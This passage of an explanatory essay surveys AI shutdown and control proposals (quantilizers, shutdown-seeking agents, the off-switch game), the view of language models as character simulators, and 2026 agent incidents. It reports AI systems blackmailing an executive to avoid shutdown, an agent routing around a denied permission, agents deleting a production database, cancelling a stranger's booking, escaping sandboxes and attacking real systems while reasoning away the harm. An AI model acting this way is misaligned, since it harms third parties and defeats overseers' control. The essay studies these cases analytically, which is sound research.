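Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer*, a machine that limits how hard it searches. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. The quantilizer starts from a trusted source of actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random.

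A careful assistant might come up with any of a million equally likely plans for filling the cauldron, one of which ends in disaster. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer keeps the 10,000 highest-scoring plans and picks one at random. In the worst case, the disastrous plan is among them and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked. A maximiser would always pick the disastrous plan if it scored highest.

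In general, if the source takes action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most $D(a)/q$. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[c]$$

With $q = 0.01$, the expected harm is at most 100 times the source's, so a disaster rate of one in a million becomes at most one in ten thousand. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the disaster would be. It also means that a quantilizer builds a second machine at most 100 times as often as its source does. This limit is reassuring if the source is a person with a bucket, but less so if the source is a programmer who already hands most jobs to AI agents.

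The guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that the source is safe enough for 100 times its harm to be tolerable and that the quantilizer chooses a whole plan at once. If it chooses step by step, the factors of 100 multiply. Suppose two steps are harmful only in combination, and the source takes each independently one time in 1,000, so it takes both one time in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately may take each one time in ten, and both one time in 100. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices.

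Another assumption is that whatever the utility function leaves out can only be harmful, or at least that any hidden benefits are limited. A source might do 1,000 units of unmeasured harm in one decision out of 1,000 and 1,000 units of unmeasured good in another, so that on average it does no net harm. But if the harmful action ranks in the top 1 percent and the good one does not, the quantilizer takes the harmful one a tenth of the time and never takes the good one, for an expected loss of 100 units. Carey (2019) proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the source carries a guarantee. *when to use quantilization* argues that this kind of hidden effect is the more realistic case for a machine that acts independently on any kind of task, because even ordinary actions can have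 very large consequences later.

Making the machine safer in this way also makes it somewhat less capable. If only one in a billion of the source's plans would cure a disease, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will choose such a plan, on average, at most once in ten million attempts. Quantilizers therefore suit jobs that people already do fairly well.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games whose rewards differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right, so a maximiser parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, so a maximiser leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball program scored by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

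The quantilizers, which learned from recordings of human players, did better than the maximisers in all three games. At hopping, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat a program that simply imitated the players, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two games. Only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, which limits how much harm a quantilizer can do but does not ensure that the quantilizer will be worth using.

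### A machine that wants to be switched off

An AI whose main goal was to be switched off would have no reason to protect its off switch. Zhang proposed such an AI in 2023, in *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*. The title refers to a creature in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that appears when somebody needs a job done, finds existence painful, and vanishes when the job is finished. The AI's first goal is to shut down, and its second is to do what its operators ask. It can reach its off switch only by solving a "tripwire problem", which should be too hard for a safe AI but easy for a dangerous one. An AI that turned out to be more capable than its builders expected would therefore switch itself off.

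Conitzer works out a version with two sandboxes, or sealed computing environments, one inside the other. The builders make the outer one as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, with an off switch between the two. If they are worried about the machine getting unrestricted access to the web, for example, they can set up a web page that shuts the machine down on its first visit. His sketch of a proof rests on four conditions:

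1. Every dangerous level of ability lies above some lower level that is already enough to reach the switch.
2. The builders test a machine between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
3. That machine presses the switch at once.
4. The builders then stop making stronger machines.

The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to make the switch harder for the product to reach.

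The blog Slime Mold Time Mold arrived at a similar idea in its August 2026 post *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment*. The post begins with DeepMind's list of programs that found loopholes in their goals. Several ended their own games, including one that killed itself at the end of the first level of *Road Runner* to avoid losing in the second. This is weak support for the proposal, since that program died to protect its score and not because death was its goal.

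The essay is more useful on the conditions that would make such a machine cooperate. Doing the task has to be easier for it than killing itself, and killing itself has to be easier than killing its user. If the task takes 5 hours of effort, reaching its off switch takes 20 and overpowering the user takes 50, the machine does the task. But if the task turns out to need 500 hours, it goes for the switch. If it can't reach the switch either, overpowering the user becomes its easiest option. In the cartoon, Meeseeks who can't complete their task turn on the man who summoned them.

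Threats may take much less effort than violence. One reader of Zhang's post asked whether the machine would threaten its operators into switching it off. Someone replied that only a machine aware of its own situation could do this, and that the tripwires are partly meant to detect such awareness. Another reader thought the failure would be fairly harmless, since the machine would end up switched off. That seems right if the operators can comply at once. The failure seems less harmless if the machine has to hurt someone to make them believe the threat, or if they switch it on again the next morning.

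If the machine can be restarted, the broom's problem returns, because a machine that wants to *stay* off can always make this a little more certain. Several readers suggested that it might build a successor to get rid of everyone who could restart it. Slime Mold Time Mold sees the same danger in a milder version of the proposal, where the machine loses points while it is awake and can put itself to sleep. Such a machine might want guards to stop anyone from waking it. According to the essay, a machine that wants to die would not need guards, but this is true only if the machine cares about ending its present run and not about what happens afterwards.

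Training might also fail to produce the wish. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a machine that gets some reward for each step towards shutdown may stay on to keep taking those steps, like the rescue robot that never leaves its ladder. Some readers of Zhang's post also objected on moral grounds that a mind that wishes not to exist might suffer.

### Uncertainty and the off switch

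Russell's remedy is to make the machine unsure of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models this as a game between a robot and a person. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

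Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20, and the person knows which value is correct.

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Propose and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the person stops the action only when it would do harm. This robot treats a hand on the switch as evidence that the action was a mistake, whereas the broom treated it only as an event that might prevent a full cauldron. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

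But the advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and a small chance of human error can then reverse it. The last column of this table assumes the person decides wrongly one time in 20.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who is always right | Wait for a person who errs 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
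| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

At 99 percent, the robot expects to do better by ignoring the fallible person, and sometimes it would be right to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But people also need an off switch for when a machine is confident and wrong, which is when it has the least reason to leave the switch working.

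Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, makes a similar point with one of Russell's examples, in which an assistant is considering an expensive hotel for its customer. If the assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60, the expected value is 10 for booking and 18 for asking first. If the range is −10 to 90, the expected values are 40 and 40.5, so the assistant books without asking if the delay would lose even one point. Neth adds that a machine that gives special weight to the worst case may turn down free information because the information might mislead it.

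Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot too unsure of what people want will defer so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the person is fallible, the robot must be somewhat uncertain to leave its switch alone, but this doesn't mean that any amount of uncertainty is enough.

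The uncertainty also has to be about the right thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates MIRI's objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to consult people because it is unsure which colour they like, but it is certain about making paperclips, so it would learn nothing useful from an order to stop. Once it had learned the colour, it would no longer need people.

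Defenders of the approach can rightly answer that a machine would no longer need correcting if it understood well enough what people want. But its builders would have to know that its range of possible goals included the right one, and they wanted an off switch because they could not be sure of such things.

### Trials on language models

Of these ideas, the quantilizer most closely resembles a method that researchers have tried on language models since 2025. In *best-of-N sampling*, a model writes $N$ answers to the same question, a second model rates them, and the user sees the highest-rated one. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the $N$, so its chance of being chosen is at most $N$ times its chance of appearing in a single try. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. An answer that the model would write one time in a million reaches the user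 at most one time in ten thousand.

The method is still vulnerable to reward hacking, where answers earn high ratings without being good. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a quarter of the training labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which people disagree in practice. In that experiment, choosing from more than 16 answers made the results worse. To counter this, the paper examines marking answers down when they differ too much from what the model would normally write.

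*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how to find the point at which searching harder for highly rated answers starts to lower their real quality, so that developers can stop there. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead penalises answers whose ratings are uncertain, and tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. In these trials uncertainty leads to caution, as it does in the off-switch game, but the model never consults anyone. The trials also concern the quality of single answers, which is a very different problem from stopping an agent halfway through a job.

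Researchers have begun to measure how language models respond to being switched off. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns records of an agent's work into shutdown tests, and cites a study from the same year that found unfinished tasks lead some top models to resist shutdown. This work is more about the size of the problem than about remedies. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that developers need to know how strong the resistance is and where it comes from before they can judge whether a remedy justifies the loss of usefulness.

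Conitzer expects trouble if someone simply gives a current language model the goal of shutting down. The model might spend all its time looking for a way to shut down and get little work done. It might also have learned from training or higher-ranking instructions to always complete every objective it receives. In that case it could delay shutting down until it had finished its other task as well as possible, which is what the broom would have done.

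## Language models as players of characters

The broom guards its switch because everything it does serves a single goal. A language model begins without such a goal, since its developers first train it only to predict text. In one influential account, the model therefore fits none of the three types on Alexander's list and is instead a *simulator* of many characters.

### Who seems to be speaking

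Developers split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The sentence "The answer is a question" supplies four exercises: after "The" comes "answer", after "The answer" comes "is", and so on. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and training reduces the total penalty

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

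where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next. This is another strictly proper scoring rule, so the model does best by giving each continuation the probability it has in text of that sort. To write something new, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The training rewards realistic text, which is often different from true text. Suppose somebody asks whether antibiotics cure a cold (they don't). The chance of a right answer depends on who seems to be answering:

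$$P(\text{right}) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \text{text})\, P(\text{right} \mid s)$$

Here $s$ ranges over the possible speakers. Say that anonymous posters get this right 40 percent of the time and pharmacists 95 percent.

- In a web forum, where one speaker in ten is a pharmacist: 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.455
- Under the heading "A hospital pharmacist replies", where nine in ten are: 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.895

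The model has learned the same things about antibiotics in both cases. This account comes from *Simulators* (2022), a Conjecture essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus. The essay quotes a user who saw the effect in OpenAI's GPT-3, which immediately gave the correct answer when the user told it to simulate a much cleverer version of itself.

### Why janus rejected the older types

janus compared a model like GPT-3 to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails, and nobody concludes that physics hasn't mastered the course. The model is likewise a rule for how text continues, and the characters, which janus calls *simulacra*, are things that happen under the rule. Some of them may be agents, oracles or genies, but the model itself is none of these:

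- Unlike an agent, GPT-3 would write a smuggler's plan for getting past the border guards, and just as readily the scene in which the guards catch him.
- Unlike an oracle, it gave likely answers, whether or not they were true, and sometimes continued a question without answering it at all.
- Unlike a genie, it treated a request as one more piece of text to continue.

Traces of this remain in much newer models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation formatting. The model treated the line as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file.

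Gwern remarked that people who use GPT long enough come to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus objected that such an agent would steer towards predictable text and resist shutdown if it could. As in LawZero's design, nobody scores the consequences of what the model writes, so training doesn't reward either behaviour. This argument is sound for a model with no further training, but the assistants people use have had much more, and janus left open how that changes them.

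Some early readers criticized the essay. According to a comment under *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, Habryka called its core thesis wrong. Turner credited it with exposing a huge oversight in earlier speculation, but did not find it useful to think of models as simulating things.

### How training selects a character

In the second stage, *post-training*, developers reward the model for good replies in conversations between a user and an assistant. Marks and colleagues argue that this mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many the model can already play. When the model learns to give a certain reply, it also learns what sort of character would give that reply.

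This would explain a strange experimental result. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Suppose the Assistant could be a competent programmer, who writes insecure code 1 percent of the time, a careless one (30 percent) or a malicious one (80 percent). Each example of insecure code changes the odds in proportion to these figures:

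| Character | Before training | After one example | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 90% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Careless | 9% | 61% | 32% |
| Malicious | 1% | 18% | 68% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have written it, so the odds would have stayed the same. In the real experiments, models trained on such requests did not become malicious. Marks and colleagues compare such training to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

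They think treating all post-training as updating of this sort goes somewhat too far. But evidence from inside the networks supports the idea. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of activity that grew stronger after this kind of training. The same pattern appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters, and researchers could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by adjusting the pattern.

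A model can also drift from a good character as the context changes. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which emotional conversations moved models away from the Assistant. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* mentions a more public case, in which xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" for a brief period. In *Persistent Personas?* (2026), characters assigned to models faded over long conversations, especially those with a goal, until the replies resembled those of a model with no assigned character. *THEATRON* (2026) tested assigned characters on long stock-trading tasks. The characters changed the models' trades in all 24 comparisons with the unprompted models, but didn't reliably produce a stable strategy across runs.

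Under the simulator model, fictional characters may also shape how the Assistant behaves. A language model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, and many of the AIs in its training text are like HAL 9000 or the Terminator. When Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was to make paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the goal almost certainly came from writing about Bostrom's thought experiment of a paperclip-making AI.

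### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which a model reads the email of a fictional company. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which an executive called Kyle Johnson is about to shut the AI down and his emails reveal an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of runs.

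The models' written reasoning sounds like that of Russell's coffee robot, and on the face of it they are relentless agents. One model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that it had to prevent its own decommissioning because it could not serve those interests afterwards.

Anthropic has since come to a different explanation. In *Teaching Claude why*, the company says it now thinks such behaviour arose largely because the first stage of training produced it and post-training failed to discourage it, rather than because post-training rewarded it by accident. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools to act with. In the technical version, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do, which it had "most likely" learned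 from science fiction.

Their best evidence against pure means-end reasoning comes from a related test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. An agent that only reasons about how to achieve its goal would have the same reasons to act under any name, so the difference must come from something else, such as the character the model associates with the name. But the rate was still quite high when the AI was named Claude.

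Kutasov and colleagues also tried several kinds of extra training:

- They trained a model on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with invented stories about AIs behaving well. Blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories weren't about blackmail.
- They trained a model on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent, but it fell to 3 percent when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons.
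- They trained a model on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. This worked as well as the best of the refusals, with a twenty-eighth of the text.

The success of good stories doesn't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail, because good stories could correct bad behaviour that came from another source. In a more direct test, cited by Marks and colleagues, researchers added more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the text for the first stage of training, and the finished assistants behaved worse. Hostile machines in fiction therefore probably contributed to the blackmail, but the headline in The Next Web is more definite than the evidence justifies.

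Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. A perfect score on one test can still mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar ones. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes frontier models failing in other ways, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

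### Threats as part of the human record

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, trace such threats to a much larger part of the training text than science fiction. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Models learn from the record of how people deal with one another, which includes contracts and acts of kindness but also ultimatums and extortion.
2. These dealings combine a few basic forms, among them rank and trade. Blackmail takes coercion from rank and a price from trade, and what it sells is silence.
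3. Blackmail therefore differs only in degree from a debt trap, or from a monopoly's take-it-or-leave-it contract.
4. A model that has a hold over someone and is under threat reproduces what people have often done in that position.

They conclude that treating the threats as a sign of pathology or malign intent is a "category error". Training on human approval makes cooperative patterns more likely but doesn't remove the others, and they expect it to fail under pressure, much as self-control does in people. They think the danger comes from the speed and scale at which AI could repeat familiar human strategies, and doesn't require alien goals.

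This fits the similar behavior of models from many developers, since they all learned from much the same record. But a faithful copy of human conduct should presumably blackmail Kyle Johnson far less than 96 percent of the time, because most human assistants who found an affair in the company's email would leave it alone. In fiction, an author who introduces an affair and a shutdown on the first page will probably use both, so Anthropic's explanation seems better on this point.

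A model that learned to make threats from humans could still have a will of its own. People learn to bargain and threaten from one another, and they still want things. Sornette and colleagues plausibly explain where the model found the strategy, but the model could still be using it to get something.

### Aims that belong to no character

AlphaZero showed that a program can learn to pursue a goal purely through reward, without any characters to imitate. Rewarding language models for completing long tasks may likewise give them aims that don't come from any character they play.

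Marks and colleagues describe a range of possible relationships between the model and the Assistant. At one extreme, the model is an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is a neutral engine on which the Assistant runs, and all the goals belong to the Assistant. Between these is a model with a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a company rewards a model for keeping users talking, and the model learns to change character whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole then prolongs the conversation, even though none of the characters wants to.

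Deception could arise in the same way. In another of their examples, developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model usually plays Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, but when asked about the Olympics it switches to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Bob doesn't know about them, so no character lies, but the answer still misleads the user about what the model knows.

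*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* predicts that the problem will grow as models become more capable. It argues that reward strengthens whatever produced a model's best reasoning. Once that reasoning is better than anything people have written, the parts of the network that imitate people will have contributed least to it, so training will favour new parts that correspond to no human character. A reader replied that reward also strengthens ordinary traits such as diligence, and that developers still train models to serve whatever goal the user sets. The reader also worried that rewarding relentless focus might evoke the best-known character with that trait, the paperclip maximiser, in which case training would produce a relentless agent by selecting a character.

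The evidence so far is mixed. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but Marks and colleagues had the impression that the Assistant's character did not become a worse guide to behaviour. They also wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it dislikes, and had the model continue the user's words. The model made the coin land on the side for the preferred task 88 percent of the time and on the other side 1 percent of the time. Across many such messages, the model before post-training typically gave the two sides about equal chances. The preference therefore affects text outside the Assistant's own lines. Either the model itself has acquired the preference, or the Assistant's tastes have spread to everything the model writes.

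In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), telling models to act as human participants barely changed how they chose goals. This might reflect tendencies that don't depend on the character, or the models might have played the character poorly. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that better stories would stop a model from learning reward hacking in training that encourages it.

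### Telling the player from the part

A model that plays a determined worker and a model that itself pursues the task will both work hard, so researchers cannot tell them apart by watching one long job. They would have to vary the character and keep the task the same. They could give an agent a job with one forbidden shortcut, and tell it in different runs that it is a scrupulous clerk, a bored temp or a fixer who always delivers. If the clerk takes the shortcut in 2 percent of runs and the fixer in 60 percent, the character explains most of the behaviour. If all three take it in about 40 percent, the pursuit of the task probably comes from something other than the character.

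The second result would need checking, because assigned characters fade over long conversations that have a goal, and all three might have turned back into the usual Assistant. Researchers could guard against this by changing the character through training, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their stories, or by checking which character's patterns are active in the network when the agent takes the shortcut. It would also be informative if an agent did something that raised its score but made no sense for any character, such as typing gibberish that happens to fool the grading program.

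Once a harness sends the email, a threat does the same damage to someone in Kyle Johnson's position whether the model is playing a blackmailer or trying to avoid shutdown. janus raised the same point in 2022, asking "aren't actions what ultimately matter?" But the difference affects what the company should do next. If the model was playing a part, a different name, better stories or a change of scene may be enough to stop it. A model that pursues its task would still have a reason to avoid shutdown under any name, and if the company deleted the emails about the affair, it would look for another way to avoid it.

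## How well the models fit the behaviour of working AI agents

By mid-2026 people were leaving AI agents to work on real computers for hours at a time, and some of the agents did things that nobody had asked for. The agents' logs and their users' accounts make it possible to compare the abstract models with behaviour that no researcher had scripted.

### A scrollbar, a database and a gym class

In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noticed an unwanted scrollbar on a web page he was building. He gave Claude Fable 5 a screenshot, asked it in one line to find the cause, and left his desk. When he came back, browser windows were opening by themselves. According to Willison's *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026), the agent had written test pages to reproduce the fault, devised its own way to take screenshots of browser windows, and built a small server to collect measurements.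 When the operating system denied it permission for one step, it got the same information another way. A safeguard then switched the session to a less capable model, which continued with the same methods, found a two-line fix and tested it. The session would have cost about $12 at full prices.

The agent understood the request. Willison wanted to know what caused the scrollbar, and he found out. The agent went to great lengths, but it restored a display setting it had changed and stopped once the fix passed its test. It fits Soares's model of a persistent agent, which gets past nearly every obstacle, but unlike the broom, it finished. The one worrying step was that it treated the refused permission like any other technical difficulty. No harm came of this, and Willison was more alarmed by how far such an agent might go if somebody had hidden malicious instructions in a file it was reading.

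The database case happened in April at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. Jer Crane, who runs the company, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. By his account, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when a login failed to match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using a credential it had found in an unrelated file. The volume turned out to hold the company's live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old, so on Saturday morning rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported a few days later that the data had been restored.

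A careless employee is a better model of this agent than either the genie or the broom. Nobody had mentioned deleting anything, so the agent can't have misread an instruction to do so. It overstepped by using a credential meant for something else and ignoring a rule against destructive commands, but the disaster came from a false belief about what the command would do. In the expected-utility formula, the mistake was in the probabilities, not the utilities. Losing the live database did nothing for the routine job, so a relentless agent that understood the command would have left the volume alone.

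When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. Crane calls this a confession, but the model wrote it after the event, in reply to an angry question, and it may be a plausible story rather than a report of what happened. Crane also blames his hosting company, whose system did not require confirmation and stored the backups in the same place as the data.

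The gym booking closely resembles the restaurant example. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes the Australian broadcaster ABC on a man named Andrew, who used an agent called OpenClaw to book his classes. He was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It removed the person in first place, described this as a test, and told him that he was now third. It could not put that person back on the list. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber-security agency, classed the incident as *specification gaming*, which means achieving an objective through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intent.

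Andrew asked whether something was possible, and the agent did it. That looks like a misreading, although people often phrase requests as questions. It also looks like excess, because the agent gave no weight to the stranger's place in the queue. But a relentless agent would have removed the other two people from the queue as well, and this one stopped after the first and said openly what it had done.

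The evidence for the story is thin. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a repost of a BBC article, it happened in April, four months before the news broke, and the man has since deleted his blog post about it and declined an interview. A reconstruction by the company Aikido Security provides firmer evidence. The company built an imitation booking system and gave it to Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness. ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) reports that the agent got round a limit on advance bookings in nine of ten runs and cancelled another member's booking in two. In one run it expressed regret about this, which somewhat resembles the model of a genie that knows but doesn't care. With only ten runs, the true rate of cancellations could be from about 3 to 56 percent.

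Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, group the database and the gym with a July break-in by OpenAI's models, and write that in all three cases the AI completed its task in a way that its controllers hadn't intended. This overstates the first two cases, because Crane never says that the routine job got done, and Andrew had moved up only one place.

### Four break-ins during security tests

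Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 is much better evidence, because the investigators had full logs and could run the same models again. They searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, involving four models and seven runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In each incident, Claude was doing a security exercise that required it to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but by mistake it did, and it attacked real systems.

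The investigators used four methods, each with its own weakness:

- They read the model's written reasoning, which may leave things out.
- They stopped the log partway and asked the model questions, though the wording of a question affected the answer.
- They examined activity inside the network with tools that sometimes produce false descriptions.
- They edited the log, for example to make it plainer that a target was real, and had the model continue from there many times. The edits could make the situation unnatural, and the model was picking up a course of action that was already under way.

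Editing the log is the most useful of these for comparing the models because it can show whether an agent misread its situation or was indifferent. If an agent attacks a real company only because it thinks the company is fictional, it should stop once the log makes clear that the company is real.

Anthropic gave roughly that explanation in July, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew the explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now describes the faults as *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and *recklessness*, which means a willingness to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

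The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that outside computers then installed. The investigators showed the model's observations, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which classified 79 percent of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly stated that the system was real at only about 1 percent of its steps. The investigators also reran one decision point with stronger signs that the target was real. The model then stated that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from 11 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent with or without the stronger signs. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from taking the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of reruns.

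Mythos 5's behaviour fits neither the literal genie nor the relentless agent. An agent that gave strangers no weight would have no reason to convince itself that they were imaginary. Mythos 5 kept producing reasons to think that nobody real was involved, and mostly stopped when it had none left. Harm to strangers therefore seems to have carried some weight in its decisions, but it found ways to reason around that harm.

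Expected-utility theory also assumes that an agent's probabilities don't depend on its wishes, but Mythos 5's did. When an investigator pointed out that the model had put the chance of a real target at 5 percent and asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent. People also adjust their estimates to suit what they want to do. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew it was misleading anyone, and describes the signs of hidden doubt inside the network as weak.

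Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to a plain misreading. It found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and assumed that the organisers had included the company in the exercise. Asked directly, it said in 89 percent of answers that the company was real, and in 75 percent that it had permission. The edits confirm that permission was what mattered:

| Added to the log | Reruns in which it acted on the real company's system |
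|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The last row is consistent with *AM-Bench*, in which agents nearly always kept to limits stated in the request. None of the four original exercises specified which systems were off limits.

Stating a limit once may not be enough on a long job, however. When the investigators reminded Mythos 5 of the limits just before a harmful step, it stopped in 90 percent of reruns, compared with 40 percent when it took three turns between the reminder and the step. An agent with a goal written into its program would behave the same way regardless of what it had just been doing. Mythos 5 seems to have kept going partly because its recent text showed it continuing with the task. Although it ran for more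 than 1,800 actions, its persistence therefore looks more like a habit than a fixed goal.

One model also tried to stop, and another stopped when told it could. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally put its own target out of reach, saw that the exercise was impossible, and tried to end it. The command failed. The model tried seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into somebody else's system. An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. When the investigators reran it with an instruction that it could quit a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding the target gone. A relentless agent would have ignored the offer as long as it saw any chance of success. An agent that wanted a high score might also have quit, because it had been told there was no penalty, so the result doesn't show which motive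 the model had. It does suggest that a working way to quit would have prevented at least some of the harm.

Anthropic found no evidence in any of the incidents that agents had goals beyond the assigned task, worked together or tried to evade oversight. Instrumental goals did appear on a small scale. Mythos 5 looked for money to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an account. It sought the money only for that purchase, and later managed without it. Omohundro's argument implies that an agent would look for money in this way. It also implies that a capable enough agent would seek money more generally, and there was no sign of that.

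### From staged and selected cases to real rates

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the situation. One was a security exercise that had no solution within its stated limits. In 82 percent of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. In another test, the models had ordinary programming jobs that they could finish only by escaping a sealed environment.

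| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Tried to get out of the sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two columns disagree, which suggests that relentlessness is not a single trait that a model has more or less of. Mythos 5.1 has the third-highest rate in the first column and the lowest in the second, and the rank correlation across the eight models is zero. Eight models is a small sample, and Anthropic warns that the exact order depends on details of the automated program that ran the tests. Still, it seems that a model can learn to respect one kind of boundary and not another.

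None of these percentages is the chance that an agent will misbehave at work. Seven runs out of 481 million transcripts is a minute share, but most of those transcripts never offered the model an impossible task and an accidental way out. The 82 percent comes from a test whose automated examiner was trying to draw out bad behaviour. The two kinds of evidence bear on different factors in

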